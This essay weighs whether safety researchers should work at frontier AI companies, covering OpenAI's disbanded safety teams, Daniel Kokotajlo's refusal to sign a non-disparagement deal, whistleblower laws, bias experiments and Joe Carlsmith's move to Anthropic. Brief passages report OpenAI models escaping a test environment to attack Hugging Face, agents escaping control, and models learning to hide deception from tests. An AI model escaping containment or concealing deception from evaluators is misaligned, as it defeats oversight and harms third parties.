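| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | OpenAI dissolved it in late 2024, after its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission that AGI should benefit everybody | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 and moved its seven staff |
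| Safety Systems | Alignment and safety testing of OpenAI's models | OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026, and the team's head left |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

A transfer to another team can end an employee's safety work. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in court in 2026 that the company had offered the team's members a chance to find other roles. She left because she saw none in which she could do the work she cared about. She said it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

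Of the closures in the table, however, Mission Alignment's probably mattered less than Superalignment's. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team whose purpose was to promote the company's stated mission. Its seven members were no substitute for the 25 people who had studied how to control a superintelligence.

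The July 2026 merger put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Critics answered that a safety team inside the research division is less independent and so has less power to delay a release. Chen's argument would be easier to assess if outsiders knew how often Glaese's teams had delayed a model against the wishes of other researchers.

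TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed the Financial Times in reporting that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team and divided the work by subject among senior staff on other teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both accounts put different people in charge of different risks, so the dispute is partly about whether those people still form a team.

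The rearrangement came just after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's openly shared AI software. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company classed as critical, so it could still restrain itself after the change. As TNW points out, spreading risk assessment across teams can help, since engineers may ignore warnings from a central office. But nobody outside OpenAI knows who made the August decision, or whether the old Preparedness team had already done the work behind it.

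Experienced people kept leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the heads of safety systems and ethics, the former leader of Mission Alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, all left within about two months. A new head of ethics or safety may be just as good, but needs time to build the kind of standing Sutskever had. A company that keeps changing these people will have few who can win an argument with the head of a product.

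### What a safety team does for the company

A safety team can add to a company's legitimacy in three main ways. Regulators may hold back if they believe competent people inside the company are already dealing with the danger. Idealistic engineers may accept jobs there that they would otherwise refuse. Customers may find it easier to justify buying a model from a company with well-known safety researchers.

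Safety researchers also make the product easier to sell. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of stopping today's models from using racist language, writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons came from people working on AGI safety. A bank would be unlikely to let a chatbot talk to its customers without such controls. The company gains this benefit without misleading anyone, because the controls make the model safer to use.

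The reassurance can still mislead people. In the autumn of 2023, a reader of OpenAI's announcement would have thought that the company's chief scientist was leading a team with a claim on a fifth of its computing power. By December, according to Kahn, the chief scientist had stopped working and managers were turning down the team's requests for chips. Anyone still reassured by the announcement was relying on outdated information. The researchers had not deceived anybody, but the reassurance depended on their presence.

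In the sum for a single job, *L* is the harm from the legitimacy that one person adds. Most of the reassurance probably comes from having a team at all, so the twenty-sixth member adds little to it unless she is well known. Sutskever's prominence made his presence very reassuring, but it also made him more useful, since he seems to have been the person who could get the chips. A famous scientist's reputation increases both the good she does in such a job and the legitimacy she lends, so she can't assume that the good will grow faster than the legitimacy.

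### Whether outsiders are reassured

There is little direct evidence, and the best of it is about recruits. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Decoder reports that some staff had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed non-profit control would keep OpenAI's development of AI ethical. In an accompanying declaration, Todor Markov, a former researcher, accused the company of using its charter "as a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent".

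If that is right, a promise of good conduct helped OpenAI recruit talented people. But the promise was about the charter and the non-profit, and a safety team might be a weaker or stronger attraction. Fortune (2025) also noted that Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, and he made his accusation in a legal dispute. Still, much of *Introducing Superalignment* is a job advertisement, which shows that OpenAI expected the team to attract applicants. Some of those applicants would otherwise have done capabilities work, and attracting them to safety work did good.

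Career advisers can spread the reassurance further. A critic of 80,000 Hours complained to the charity that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety that had little to do with safety. One was in IT support, and another was for a software engineer to help build powerful AI products. Applicants could click through to the company without seeing a warning about its record. The charity removed one of the posts, but the critic found nine months later that little else had changed. A reader who trusts the charity may well conclude that any job at such a company helps with safety, though this example doesn't show how many people took a job for that reason.

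There is less sign that customers care. OpenAI closed one safety team after another, yet in August 2026 it was still earning revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, with business customers bringing in more than ChatGPT. Its models had also improved enormously, so customers might have bought even more if the teams had survived. But if a safety team were a large part of what they were paying for, closing the teams would probably have caused some visible loss.

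Regulators do not seem to have relaxed much either, at least recently. Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped control, and 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI's advertising, user data and internal policies. But these actions followed public scandals or covered subjects other than safety. A safety team is more likely to influence regulators in a quiet year, when officials are deciding whether a new law is needed. In August 2024, California's legislature was close to deciding on a bill covering the most powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and it would be useful to know whether any legislator found the company's objections more convincing because of its safety staff.

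A survey experiment could measure this better. Researchers could give officials, job applicants and corporate buyers the same description of an AI company, mention a safety team to half of them, and ask whether they would support a new rule, accept a job or sign a contract. They could also vary the team's size and its leader's fame to estimate what one more person adds. Studies of corporate AI ethics teams could help too, but only if they include people outside the company, because interviews with the teams about their influence on products measure something closer to *G*. An experiment would not show whether the trust was deserved. Judging that would require knowing the team's budget and how often managers overruled it.

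Outsiders may learn more when safety researchers leave. OpenAI had some of the best models and ample resources, so someone who wanted to make AI safe gave up a great deal by leaving. Lawfare infers that such departures are a warning in themselves, because the researchers would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. If so, a safety researcher's presence might reassure people partly because they assume she would leave if things went badly.

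The inference is too strong, since safety researchers also leave because the job has become unpleasant or because they expect to do better research elsewhere. Many say nothing critical afterwards, and at that time OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what they could say. Sutskever's farewell was much warmer than Leike's, so the two would have given outsiders very different impressions of the same team. A resignation can warn people only if they hear the reason for it. If the researcher instead stays on a team that no longer gets what it needs, outsiders may keep assuming that all is well.

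### The charge that safety work serves scaling

Some critics think the problem goes much deeper than one broken promise. They argue that most safety work at frontier companies either enables the companies to keep scaling up their models or gives them an excuse for doing so. If they are right, a researcher's refusal to do capabilities work doesn't help much, because her employer will use her safety work to support or justify further scaling.

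The critics have good examples of safety work that helps companies build more capable AI, starting with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tests of dangerous abilities can also give engineers a score to improve, and a better understanding of how a model works inside may suggest ways to make it more efficient. The critics also object to plans that use AI to supervise AI, because these plans require models as good as human researchers before anyone has solved alignment.

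Superalignment's main plan was open to this objection. An AI that can do alignment research about as well as a person can probably also do capabilities research. The team hoped to check it thoroughly and then direct it at safety, but a company that built such a researcher would have been strongly tempted to use it for both. People who think AI of this kind is coming anyway will see the plan as a sensible use of it, while those who think the companies could still stop will see it as a reason to build what they fear.

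Critics who call safety work an excuse compare AI with other industries. Engineers who design a dangerous machine usually first decide what it is for, where people will use it and who will operate it, then make it safe for those conditions. AI companies want one model that everybody can use for everything. If the leaders rule out a narrower product, a safety researcher can only patch a system that grows faster than she can study it, and her role becomes nearly ceremonial. The company can meanwhile use her work to argue against stricter rules and to recruit more idealistic engineers.

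Whether a piece of safety work enables scaling depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have released the model anyway, in a more dangerous state, the work made people safer. If it couldn't have sold the model until safety researchers fixed it, their work brought the release forward, as feedback training probably did. A test that finds a dangerous ability can slow scaling, as in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed its next model. To support the claim that "most" safety work serves scaling, somebody would have to sort the work in this way, and probably nobody could do that without access to the companies' decisions.

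OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment is also some evidence against the first half of the charge. If the team's research would obviously have helped the next model, managers would have had a selfish reason to give the team chips. They reportedly refused, which suggests that they saw little commercial use in the research. The second half is more plausible. An announcement costs almost nothing and brings goodwill at once, while a fifth of a company's chips is very expensive. A company could gain most of the goodwill in the first week and then give the team too few chips. This could happen without anyone intending it, since managers who were short of chips and had a product to launch would produce the same result.

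A researcher who builds tests for deception can judge her work by what happens when a model fails one. If managers delay the release or retrain the model to remove the deception, her work reduces risk. If they train the model until it passes and never check whether it has merely learned to hide its deception, she has helped them sell a dangerous model by making it look safe. She can find out which is closer to the truth by following two or three failed tests through to the decision, and it would be worth doing so before she decides whether the critics are right about her job.

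### Ten worried employees at a careless company

Other safety researchers share much of this pessimism about the companies but still advise some people to stay. They imagine a company that is in a hurry and doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI seriously, and ask what could be done there if about ten employees did. In this scenario, the company talks about safety now and then, and its managers won't slow down or spend much, but they leave staff fairly free to start projects.

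The ten would have to choose measures that need so few resources and cause their colleagues so little trouble that the company finds it easier to tolerate the ten than to fire them. They could watch how the company uses its own models internally, do safety research with those models, and collect evidence of danger that might persuade managers or governments to do more. This wouldn't make a reckless company safe, but if nobody else would do it, even simple precautions could lower the chance of a disaster enough to be worthwhile.

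A safety researcher can matter more at a company with ten of them, where she may be the only person available to set up a particular safeguard, than at a company with many, where she would mostly add to work that others would do anyway. People who make this argument therefore often advise safety staff, depending on their skills, against quitting a company that has very few of them. They think an additional person matters much less at Anthropic, where many employees would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

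Researchers who commented on the argument thought it greatly exaggerated what ten people could do. One, with experience at Google, said that almost any useful work disrupts other people's. The systems that run large models are complicated, and a change that looks harmless can break them. Even finding out how something works means interrupting busy colleagues, because information spreads poorly in any company of more than a thousand people. The same critic thought that reviewing internal use of the models after the fact was a likely exception. It would still inconvenience others, but less, and the ten could offer useful analyses in return.

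They also disagreed about computing power. Ten people among 1,000 researchers might expect 1% of it. The optimists first estimated 3%, because much of what the ten wanted would be easy to justify for other reasons. The critic started at 1% and lowered it to about 0.3%, because managers would value their work less than everyone else's, but thought even that would allow useful safety research. Another commenter doubted that a careless company would give 3% to people working on something it did not care about, and thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment. In the invented example of a company that doubles its chips every year, 3% is 45 units over four years, which is more than the smallest amount OpenAI's pledge could mean and less than the largest.

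Superalignment's history supports the sceptics on this point. The team had 25 people, a public pledge and, for a few months, a co-founder in charge, but it still could not get the chips it wanted. Ten employees with none of these advantages should plan to get very little. However, the team wanted those chips for ambitious research, while the argument for the ten is about precautions that need few resources, and the history doesn't show whether managers would have blocked those too.

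Much depends on who the ten are. The critic was more hopeful about a well-chosen group than about ten safety researchers picked at random, and the optimists agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Such people are rare in a field that selects mostly for research ability. If the researchers collect evidence of danger, a company that dislikes the findings can forbid them to publish or stop the work early. But the company might also pay more attention to evidence from its own staff than to the same evidence from outside, so the researchers could be more or less useful there than at an independent institute.

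Even a researcher with almost no power might have reasons to stay. She can learn how the company makes decisions, and people who build models may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch with a colleague who worries about it. If managers behave recklessly, she can record her objections in writing or report the managers to the authorities. If the company's politics shift, it helps to have someone already there. But all of these depend on her acting when the time comes. A critic of such jobs asked when these researchers would resist, if they had not done so yet. A researcher who can't name anything that would make her object openly should take that question seriously.

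### When the company is worse

One more safety worker may do the most good at the most careless company, because few others there will do her work. But any reassurance she gives is also most misleading there. A careful company deserves much of the trust its safety staff bring it, while a careless one can use that trust to delay rules it badly needs.

Suppose a safety researcher would reduce risk by 1 unit (the units are arbitrary) at a careful company that already has 200 safety researchers, where the trust she adds does no harm. At a careless company with ten, she would reduce it by 10 units. If she works there unnoticed, she does ten times as much good as she would at the careful company. But if the careless company announces her appointment to the press, and this persuades officials to drop a rule that would have reduced risk by 30 units, her joining increases risk by 20 units overall,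 even if she does her job perfectly.

People can sometimes do good work at a company without lending it legitimacy. The ten employees could run their safeguards without appearing in any announcement. Someone the company wants to show off can decline interviews, ask it not to use her name in lobbying, or state her disagreements in public before she starts. But a researcher who refuses every public role may lose the standing she needs to get chips, and officials who never hear of her can't ask for her opinion.

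A prominent recruit has the most bargaining power before the announcement, when the company still wants her name. OpenAI pledged a specific percentage of its computing power over a set period, which is more than most companies offer, but the team had no agreed way to tell whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge. A recruit in Leike's position could ask for a fixed amount of computing power each quarter and permission to publish how much the team received. If the company refused, she would have reason to doubt the promise before lending it her name. If it agreed and then fell short, outsiders would know within months without her having to resign to tell them.

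## Daniel Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI: money, silence and judgement

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI usually signed away the right to criticise the company to keep shares they had already earned. The public learned of this because Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted how many people had left OpenAI's safety teams, refused to sign such an agreement.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He had once expected AGI in about 2050, but by 2024 he thought there was an even chance of it by 2027. He also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, he recalled telling Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Kokotajlo thought the safety board OpenAI ran with Microsoft rarely slowed anything down.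 He said Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft replied that the test used no OpenAI model. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

### The price of refusing

Under OpenAI's exit agreement, departing staff would "retain all equity Units" that had vested by their last day in return for promising not to criticise the company. Vested equity is equity an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was offering people something most of them thought they owned. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who found that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it.

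Kokotajlo valued his shares at roughly $1.7 million and guessed that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, he was risking a drop in that net worth from about $2 million to $300,000. He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He added that his family was doing fine, but that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

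An altruist had a real reason to sign, because $1.7 million given to malaria charities would save about 240 lives on the estimates in the finance example. One commenter answered that someone who has secretly promised never to criticise an AI company should not lead work on AI policy, which Kokotajlo was well placed to do. That seems right, because officials would not know that their adviser had to leave out any criticism of the company.

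*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, gives the sequence of events. On 11 May 2024 Kokotajlo confirmed in an online comment that he had refused to sign. Piper published her first report on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms.

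Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Business Insider reports that Altman signed them. A chief executive may sign papers without reading them closely, but Todor Markov, the former researcher who testified about OpenAI's charter, declared in court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune.

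On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former employees from it, unless the promise was mutual. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

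So the threat had worked for years without OpenAI carrying it out. As far as anyone outside the company knows, everyone who left before Kokotajlo signed, possibly more than 500 people. Each of them could weigh a fortune against the right to make a few criticisms that perhaps nobody would notice. Because signers could not mention the agreement, someone about to leave also couldn't find out whether others objected to it. Several hundred people gained from the risk Kokotajlo took alone.

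Some former employees remained cautious. One received the release but noticed that he still could not say there had been anything to release him from, and had to ask the company's permission to mention it. Piper also reported that when people objected to losing their shares, OpenAI had threatened to shut them out of future share sales instead. OpenAI was private, so its shares were of little practical use to anyone excluded from those sales.

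### The Right to Warn letter and the law

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
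- to let staff raise such concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, whereas much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

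Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for offering few details. Their confidentiality agreements partly explain this, but outsiders still could not check the warning. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. Five senators wrote to Altman about this, but the regulator has announced no action.

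California has since given AI employees some protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers may not punish or contractually silence staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel.

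SB 53 would have only partly helped Kokotajlo. Its special protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear whether a forecaster would qualify. He had also lost confidence in the company as a whole, which is harder to report as a specific danger. Above all, he wanted to speak to the public, and the law gives employees no general right to talk to journalists or post on a blog.

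A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would make restrictive agreements unenforceable against people who report AI risks in good faith, let them sue in open court and award them double back pay. In mid-2026 the bill was still pending in Congress, as was a Michigan bill with protections against retaliation in that state's legislature.

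Elsewhere, employees depend heavily on company policy. Anthropic used similar non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements until it began removing them in June 2024. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that no such agreement can prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google got 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got 0. OpenAI has published its full whistleblowing policy, but AIWI warns that the company's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary.

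### Pressures on someone who stays

Legal protection helps employees only if they already think something is wrong, and a job can gradually persuade them that everything is fine. The researcher who builds tests for deception has to estimate all the good and harm of her own job, and she gains if she concludes that she should stay.

Even a slight bias can change that answer. Suppose she estimates, in arbitrary units, the good she does at 100, the extra harm at 60 and the harm from the legitimacy she lends at 35. The net is +5. If the good is really 10% lower, at 90, and the harms are 10% higher, at 66 and 38.5, the net is −14.5.

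Money is the most obvious source of such a bias. OpenAI pays its employees, who number about 4,000, an average of $1.5 million in stock, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Unvested shares give the researcher a reason to stay, and vested shares give her a reason to want the company to grow, which may continue to influence her for years after she leaves.

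Companies can loosen the first of these holds. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped its rule that new staff must work six months before any equity vests. A new employee who dislikes what she finds can now leave early with some equity, though later shares still depend on her staying. Anthropic still had a six-month wait when Jacob Coxon left after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held OpenAI shares.

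Status and colleagues can matter as much as money. A frontier company offers the researcher a job that her field admires and news that outsiders won't hear for months. If most of her clever, likeable colleagues think the company is behaving well, she has to disagree with her friends every day to keep thinking otherwise. She may also soften her criticism so that managers keep inviting her to meetings. Each concession may be sensible, since a critic without access achieves little from inside, but after enough of them she no longer uses her access to criticise the company.

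These pressures are difficult to tell apart. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. They stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, as Platformer noted, but many also admired Altman and thought the board had acted badly. An employee who signed would have found it hard to say how much each reason counted.

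### What experiments show about self-serving judgement

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how a stake affects judgement. Pairs of students read the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. They privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then bargained over a settlement for small sums of real money. When students knew their side before reading, plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

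The students had every reason to predict honestly, so the experiment suggests that having a stake changes how people take in evidence, not just what they are willing to say about it.

This happens to professionals too. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 auditors from one of the largest American accounting firms judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside business that dealt with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules. Nobody was paying them to be lenient, so imagining themselves on one side was enough to sway their judgement.

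Disclosing a conflict of interest may not remove the bias it creates. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers whose pay depended on the accuracy of the guess suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the other person guessed too high suggested $20.16 if the conflict was secret and $24.16 if they had to disclose it. Perhaps the advisers who disclosed felt entitled to exaggerate, or expected listeners to discount their advice.

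The comparison with AI companies is loose. A safety researcher spends years on her question, colleagues can check her work, and she too would die in the catastrophe she might be underestimating, so she has more reason to be accurate than any student had. But the experimenters found bias where the evidence was ambiguous, and the evidence on whether a future model will escape human control is far more ambiguous than the evidence in a lawsuit over a motorcycle. The sums at stake are also thousands of times larger. Safety staff are probably biased too, though nobody knows by how much.

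### Whether safety staff should take equity

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith set off a public argument on this point with an essay about his move to Anthropic, where he was going to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, since he might have to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release, and would then lose a great deal of money by saying so. The commenter considered avoiding that position one of the most basic precautions someone in such a job could take.

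An Anthropic employee who holds equity answered that the equity did not affect his decisions much. He did not notice it influencing him at all when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and he thought the good he could do with the proceeds was worth the risk. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect.

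The employee conceded that outsiders had reason to worry. He said he was certainly biased, but he believed that equity accounted for only a tiny fraction of his bias. Most of it, he said, came from things like his social surroundings, his secure and prestigious job, his dislike of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know.

The auditors' experiment shows that professionals can lean towards a client without noticing, so the employee's report about his own mind should not reassure anyone much. But the auditors leaned without any money at stake, which fits his view that belonging to one side matters more than owning shares in it. Because the experiment compared groups, it can't show whether he is biased, and he may well be right about himself. Still, someone whom equity had corrupted would probably give the same answer, so a company cannot rely on such answers when it decides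 whom to trust with a safety evaluation.

Another commenter accepted that equity probably harms people's judgement less than having friends who all believe the same thing, and concluded that people should refuse the equity and also have a plan for handling their friends' influence. Readers also disagreed about how equity affects an employee's credibility. She may be more persuasive inside the company if a slowdown would cost her as much as it would cost her colleagues. But outsiders often dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, and may take it more seriously from someone who owns no shares.

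Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and saw two ways it could do harm. Equity might distort an employee's view of what is safe, or she might see the danger clearly and still prefer the option that makes her richer. He wanted to avoid both, but he also gave weight to what the money could do for charity, his family and his freedom to choose later work. He decided to accept the equity for the time being, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and give up the shares if he changed his mind.

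That plan leaves the decision to the person whose judgement is in question, after he has spent some time among Anthropic's staff. Carlsmith's thoughts about pay policy are more promising. A company could pay safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as their colleagues' pay. If it paid them less, or if they were expected to refuse their shares, some good researchers would choose capabilities work instead.

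### The claim that insiders will be corrupted

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) that people who take jobs at frontier companies to influence them are deluded and should quit. She wrote that one altruist in a company of a thousand people will not change it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She thought safety staff had some chance of shaping these companies while they were small, but lost it once ChatGPT succeeded and the race began. Her gravest complaint was that people avoid speaking about the danger because of confidentiality agreements, because they want a company to hire them one day, or because their friends work at one.

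A reader called Jason added that almost everybody believes they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everybody. A simple model shows why a newcomer is especially exposed. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and her 999 colleagues put it at 10%, so that the average is 10.04%. If everyone then moves a tenth of the way towards the average, she drops to about 46%, while each colleague rises by 0.004 percentage points. The total movement in each direction is equal, but only she has noticeably changed her mind. On a team of ten, she would still drop to about 46%, but each colleague would rise by 0.4 points, a hundred times as much. For someone who hopes to persuade colleagues, the size of her team therefore matters more than the size of the company.

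Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore that her claim did not match his impression of the people he knew. He thought people who want jobs in AI policy face more pressure to keep quiet than people at the companies do. He also argued that working at a company gives people expertise and an audience, so some of them can warn the public more effectively.

Kokotajlo is a counterexample to the claim that corruption is inevitable. After two years at OpenAI he was more worried than when he arrived, and he was ready to lose most of his wealth to say so. William Saunders, who signed the letter with him, left after three years and told the US Senate that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. But the public hears about the people who speak out. Someone who joined worried and stopped worrying has no reason to write a resignation letter, so whistleblowers' cases cannot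 show how common that is.

An insider may become less afraid because she has learned something, not because she has been corrupted. Elmore says that only someone already compromised would have chosen this path. That claim is impossible to test, because any insider who disagrees is counted as another example of it. Campaigners also have friends who agree with them and reputations that depend on the danger being real. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signer, now work at Anthropic. Elmore could call that a relapse, while Cotton-Barratt could say that two people who know the risks of such a job as well as anyone decided it was still worth doing.

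Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, but not that he is right. By November 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to the 2030s, and both forecasts were honest.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Jason suggested that people who join anyway could state publicly what would make them reconsider and what would make them leave. The experiments give this some indirect support. Babcock's students judged the lawsuit more evenly when they read it before they had a side, so the best time to write these conditions is before accepting the offer. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found that people choosing a police chief changed their idea of what the job required to suit the male candidate, unless they had committed to criteria before learning the candidates' sex.

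The researcher needs a condition she can check, which Rotblat lacked. If she writes "I will leave if the company becomes reckless", she can redefine recklessness each year. She would find it much harder to reinterpret "I will leave if managers twice release a model that failed my deception tests without fixing the cause", especially if a friend has a copy. Neither experiment tested whether people actually resign when their conditions come true.

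Jason, like 80,000 Hours, also recommended savings, for reasons that are mostly common sense. Kokotajlo could say no partly because his family was comfortable without the shares, but one man's case does not show how much savings would help others. Savings do more to protect a researcher's ability to leave than her judgement about whether she should. With two years' expenses in the bank she can afford to resign, but she may still convince herself that she should stay until the next million dollars vests.

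The evidence suggests that friends and advisers outside the company can help, depending on what they do. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff tried to reduce the bias they had found in the lawsuit experiment. Telling students about the bias did not help, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. When students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% without the exercise. So an adviser who only reminds the researcher that money corrupts probably won't help her. One who has her write down the best reasons for leaving, and goes through them with her twice a year, may help. The adviser should not own shares in the company, and if he works for a campaign against it, she needs a second adviser.

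Giving up equity is the only one of these measures that removes a pressure instead of helping the researcher resist it. It also costs the most, and the auditors' experiment suggests that considerable bias would remain, because the researcher would still belong to the company and like the people there. It is most worthwhile for the few people whose judgement can stop a release and for those the public has to believe.

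Pledging shares to charity does less to protect an employee's judgement, because she still wants a high share price. If she keeps her equity, she can at least sell whenever the rules allow and put the money into something that does not depend on AI. At a private company, though, managers largely decide when she can sell.

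## Joe Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, although he thought the company had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, where he came to lead a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He put the chance that such AI would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try yet.

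Carlsmith's new job was to help write Claude's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants its AI model to have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said this might be the best way for him to help, but he was not confident and wanted to learn more from inside. One commenter wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith found the objections weaker than the critic did.

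### One employee and the company's overall effect

Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance. He believed a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders, and he considered Anthropic unusually likely to do them. It can study alignment on the newest models and publish the results, show the public when models behave alarmingly, set an example by testing models for danger, and support regulation. At the right moment, it could also put a great many AI models to work on alignment. He thought these benefits outweighed the harm of Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race. But he was wary of any hope that depended on Anthropic badly damaging its own business.

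Carlsmith did not base his decision on that judgement. He knew safety researchers at organisations he thought much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believed they did good there and were right to stay. One person's work can do good even if the organisation as a whole does harm.

Carlsmith conceded that there is a presumption against joining a harmful organisation. To a first approximation, he wrote, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation already does, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. The good she does in her own work can outweigh that harm, but she has to check whether it does in her case and allow for her biases.

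Suppose a company does 1,000 units of net harm a year and has 5,000 employees who all strengthen it equally. Each adds 0.2 units of harm. A safety researcher whose project prevents 1 unit does 0.8 units of net good. If her project prevents only 0.1 units, she does net harm, even if she works only on safety.

The two effects are hard to separate in Carlsmith's own job. A better constitution may make Claude both safer and more pleasant to use. Lawfare observed that the document seems to work as product strategy, because many people prefer the tone and apparent thoughtfulness of Claude's answers to those of its competitors. If that is right, the writing that reduces risk also brings in revenue, which Anthropic can spend on training its next model.

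Carlsmith also considered the objection that the worst danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and that better instructions won't help with a model that ignores them. He had some sympathy with this view, but answered that a model could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he asked for. He added that a lot of behaviour falls between obedience and open defiance, and that the wording of the instructions might affect how well training works. These are reasons to think the work has some value, but they don't show that it is worth more than research on making models obey.

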